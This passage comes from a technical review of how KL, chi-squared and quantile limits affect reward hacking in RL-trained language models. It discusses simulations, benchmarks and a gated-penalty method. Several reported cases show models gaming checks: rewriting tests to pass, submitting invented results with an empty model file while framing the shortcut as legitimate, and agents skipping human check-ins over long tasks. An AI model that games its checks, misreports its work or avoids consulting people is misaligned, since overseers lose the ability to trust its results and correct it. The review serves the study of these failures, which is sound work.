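$$|\,p_H - p_{H,\text{base}}\,| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

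A small KL divergence therefore guarantees few hacks only if the base model also produces few. At 0.02 nats, the formula limits the change to 10 percentage points. The exact equation above gives tighter limits of 0.3% for the one-in-a-million exploit and 28% for the common flaw.

They also prove that idealized training from the base model with a KL penalty keeps the divergence below $(1 - p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the initial acceptance rate. For a model that starts at 21%, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.02 nats requires a $\beta$ of about 40. Developers who use the penalty typically choose 0.1 or less, which is too small for the bound to guarantee much.

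In simulations without a penalty, the change in correctness depended on what share of the accepted outputs were hacks at the start. When 10% were hacks, correctness rose along with reward. When 30% were hacks, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were hacks, it fell throughout. This is partly because hacks influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so a common hack gets more reinforcement.

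Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules, using a program that checked only the last two digits to grade its answers. Before this training, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the program rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the program accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If GRPO had preserved the initial proportions among accepted answers, roughly half of them would have been correct.

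### When staying close preserves the flaw

A KL penalty pulls those proportions back towards the base model's, which can help or harm. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checking program accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Wrong answers made up about 13% of the base model's accepted answers.

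When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced this share to 2.5%. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.3$ returned the share to the base model's level but lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, the share changed little on average at one learning rate and rose by 60 percentage points at a higher one.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to shared weights. When the program rejects an answer on one problem, that answer becomes less probable on the other problems too, so an exploit that works on almost no problems tends to die out, while one that works on all of them is not suppressed in this way. When they gave each problem its own copy of the network, the effect disappeared. The direction of the change also depended on the learning rate, and the model was tiny, so the experiment is better evidence that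 the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in real models.

*Rate or Fate? (2026)* models how the total probability of bad outputs changes when the checker makes random mistakes. Without a penalty, this probability goes to 0% if the checker accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, and to 100% if it accepts them less often. With any positive KL penalty, the probability settles at an intermediate level, but it can be arbitrarily close to 100% when $\beta$ is small.

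### Exploit rates before and after training

Measurements on larger models are also mixed. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks and rewarded it for passing their original tests, about three per task. A second suite, with about 105 tests per task, identified incorrect programs that passed the original tests. The share of such programs stayed level over 400 training steps, even without a KL penalty. Base models without this training made the same errors. Training with the larger suite instead improved performance on new tasks by only 0.2 percentage points.

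In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve arithmetic puzzles in a setting where the models could also rewrite the test, and found large increases in cheating. They first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on over 96% of puzzles when it always chose its most probable token. Cheating also increased on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the rate of cheating rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after both stages of training. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%.

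Li and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises because the errors in Zhang's tests were specific to single tasks, while rewriting the test works on every puzzle. They have not tested this explanation on the models in question. The amount of training and the type of task also differed.

Agents with more tools show a similar range. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and pretraining. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mostly on supervised examples. This comparison is less direct than comparing one model before and after training, because the two training processes also differ in other ways.

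The puzzle experiment also shows that the choice of base model matters. If the fine-tuned model cheats 1.2% of the time, a policy that always cheats has a KL divergence of 4.4 nats from it. The divergence is 13.8 nats from an earlier model that cheats once in a million attempts. Measuring from the fine-tuned model thus counts the cheats in its training data as normal behavior. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved more puzzles than under any other remedy they tried.

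### A rare answer that is excellent

Some of the rare outputs that a limit holds back are good answers rather than exploits. Consider two answers of equal length to a hard problem, each with a base probability of one in a million. One is excellent, and the other merely gets a high proxy score. A limit that depends only on base probabilities cannot favour the excellent one.

KL and chi-squared divergences depend only on each output's probability under the policy and the base model. Quantile selection caps every output's probability at the same multiple of its base probability. Typical sets and thresholds on whole outputs use only base probability and length. None of these quantities would change if the policy swapped the probabilities of the two answers, so for every permitted policy that favours the excellent answer, there is also a permitted policy that favours the exploit.

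The next premise is that the proxy scores the exploit at least as high as the excellent answer. Optimization then does not favour the excellent answer over the exploit, whatever the value of $\beta$ or $q$. Under a KL penalty, even a small lead in score can make the exploit far more common, as section 2 showed. If the proxy instead scores the excellent answer higher, training will favour that answer because of the proxy, not the limit.

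The premise of equal base probabilities is the easiest to dispute, because a capable base model may find good solutions far more often than exploits. The limits then help to preserve that advantage. They work least well on tasks that the base model can barely do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* makes the related point that, with a poor reference policy, a strong penalty prevents good performance and a weak one permits exploitation.

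The argument applies only partly to limits on single tokens, because two answers with the same total probability can distribute it differently across their tokens. A cutoff would block an exploit that depends on one bizarre token, but it would also block an excellent proof or design that depends on one equally improbable token to express a surprising idea.

Moya and colleagues prove a broader result with a similar swap. If someone exchanged the labels "correct" and "hack" on all the outputs that the checking program accepts, the prompts, outputs, rewards and updates in the training record would stay the same. A method that uses only this record would therefore make the same changes under either labelling. If those changes made hacks rarer under one labelling, they would make correct answers rarer under the other, so no such method can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers.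 It might still succeed on a particular task, and the proof does not apply when developers have other information about which outputs are correct.

Their own remedy audits some or all of the accepted answers to check whether they are correct, then steers training away from the hacks it finds. The correction is designed not to change how fast the acceptance rate grows. In the digit experiment, auditing every accepted answer raised final correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

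### Penalizing only doubtful rewards

Gated regularization addresses the equal-probability argument by also using information about the reward. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply a KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of outputs whose proxy scores look least trustworthy. They tested this on image generators, with two additional reward models as a check.

They calculate each image's uncertainty as the share of other images in the batch that it beats under the proxy, minus its average share under the two additional models. For example, an excellent image that beats 95% of the batch under the proxy and an average of 90% under the other models has an uncertainty of 0.05. An exploit that also beats 95% under the proxy but only 20% under the others has an uncertainty of 0.75. The penalty then applies only to the exploit, even if the two images have the same base probability.

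The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, rendering text and arranging objects as instructed. Quality is the score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not part of the training reward or the gate.

| Training | Text: proxy | Text: quality | Objects: proxy | Objects: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
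| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Gated penalty with resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same, with a diversity bonus | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The gated penalty scored nearly as high on the proxy as training without a penalty and lost much less quality. But the ordinary KL penalty had the highest quality on both tasks, and part of the full method's advantage came from its bonus for varied images. The results support gating as a better compromise between reward and quality, but don't show that it removes exploitation.

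The method did better at producing pictures the base model rarely produces. The researchers trained models on pictures of one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. Models trained with an ordinary KL penalty succeeded 9% or 27% of the time, depending on the penalty's strength. The model trained without a penalty succeeded 28% of the time, and the full method 38%.

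Gating depends on the additional reward models making different mistakes from the proxy. If they all overrate flattery, a flattering answer has low uncertainty and is not penalized. He and colleagues also reset the reference model periodically, which weakens the penalty over time (section 2), so an exploit that goes unpenalized once can become part of the reference for the next round.

### Long tasks made of ordinary steps

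Small changes can also compound over a long task. If a policy makes each of 200 steps 5% more probable than the base model does, the probability ratio for the whole run is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

Suppose an agent can stop at each of 200 steps to check with a person. The base model checks 5% of the time, so it completes all 200 steps without checking in $0.95^{200}$ of its runs, about one in 28,500. If a policy checks 0.25% of the time, 61% of its runs contain no check. Each time it continues without checking, it makes the choice the base model would make 95% of the time.

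This policy's KL divergence is 0.04 nats per step but 8.2 nats over the run, so limits on the whole run restrain it more than limits on single steps. At most 0.35% of runs could lack a check under the quantilizer, 5.9% under the chi-squared limit and 52% under the KL limit.

A likelihood threshold gives no protection, because continuing is the most probable choice at every step. A typical set could in principle reject the run as too predictable, as with the 100 heads in section 7, because the surprise of each decision is 0.15 nats below its entropy. But if the agent also writes 100 other tokens per step, the difference is only about 0.0015 nats per token, which is far too small to fall outside a practical band.

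Token-by-token selection (section 5) compounds even faster. Choosing the better half of the options at each of 100 tokens permits a ratio of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and a KL divergence of up to 69 nats. A value of $q$ therefore means little unless developers also specify whether it applies to tokens, steps or whole tasks.

### Natural prose and unusual plans

One informal view is that a KL penalty keeps a model's sentences natural but does little to constrain its plans. The model might then write long, elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to a blatant exploit.

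The arithmetic partly supports this. If a policy writes strange prose that adds 1 nat of divergence per token, a 500-token reply adds 500 nats, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 25 units of reward. Adopting a plan that the base model follows in 5% of cases adds 3 nats, so the penalty is 0.15 units. The plan can then run to thousands of tokens with little further penalty if the base model would continue it in the same way, as happened with the silent teacher.

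Thaman describes an exploit of this kind by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had to build a machine-learning system in five steps. It read the script that checked submissions, inferred that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Across the models in the benchmark, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, often one that presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. This shows that fluent reasoning often accompanies exploitation, though the benchmark did not test the effect of a KL penalty.

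The penalty can still deter plans that the base model rarely begins. A plan that it begins once in a billion runs adds 20.7 nats, or about one unit of reward at the same $\beta$, which roughly cancels the reward for passing when that is also 1. The penalty depends on how rare the plan is, not on how long it lasts or how much harm it does.

### The five cases side by side

The table gives the highest frequency that each limit permits when applied to whole outputs or whole runs. The last two columns are for a threshold and a band that admit ordinary replies, and the first row is for a reply that is mostly a loop.

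| Output | Base model | KL, 4.6 nats | Chi-squared, 99 | Quantile, q = 1% | Likelihood threshold | Typical set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or looping reply | 0.01% | 57% | 10% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Rare fluent exploit | 0.0001% | 38% | 1% | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Common flaw | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rare excellent answer | 0.0001% | 38% | 1% | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
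| 200 steps without a check | 0.0035% | 52% | 5.9% | 0.35% | 100% | 100% |
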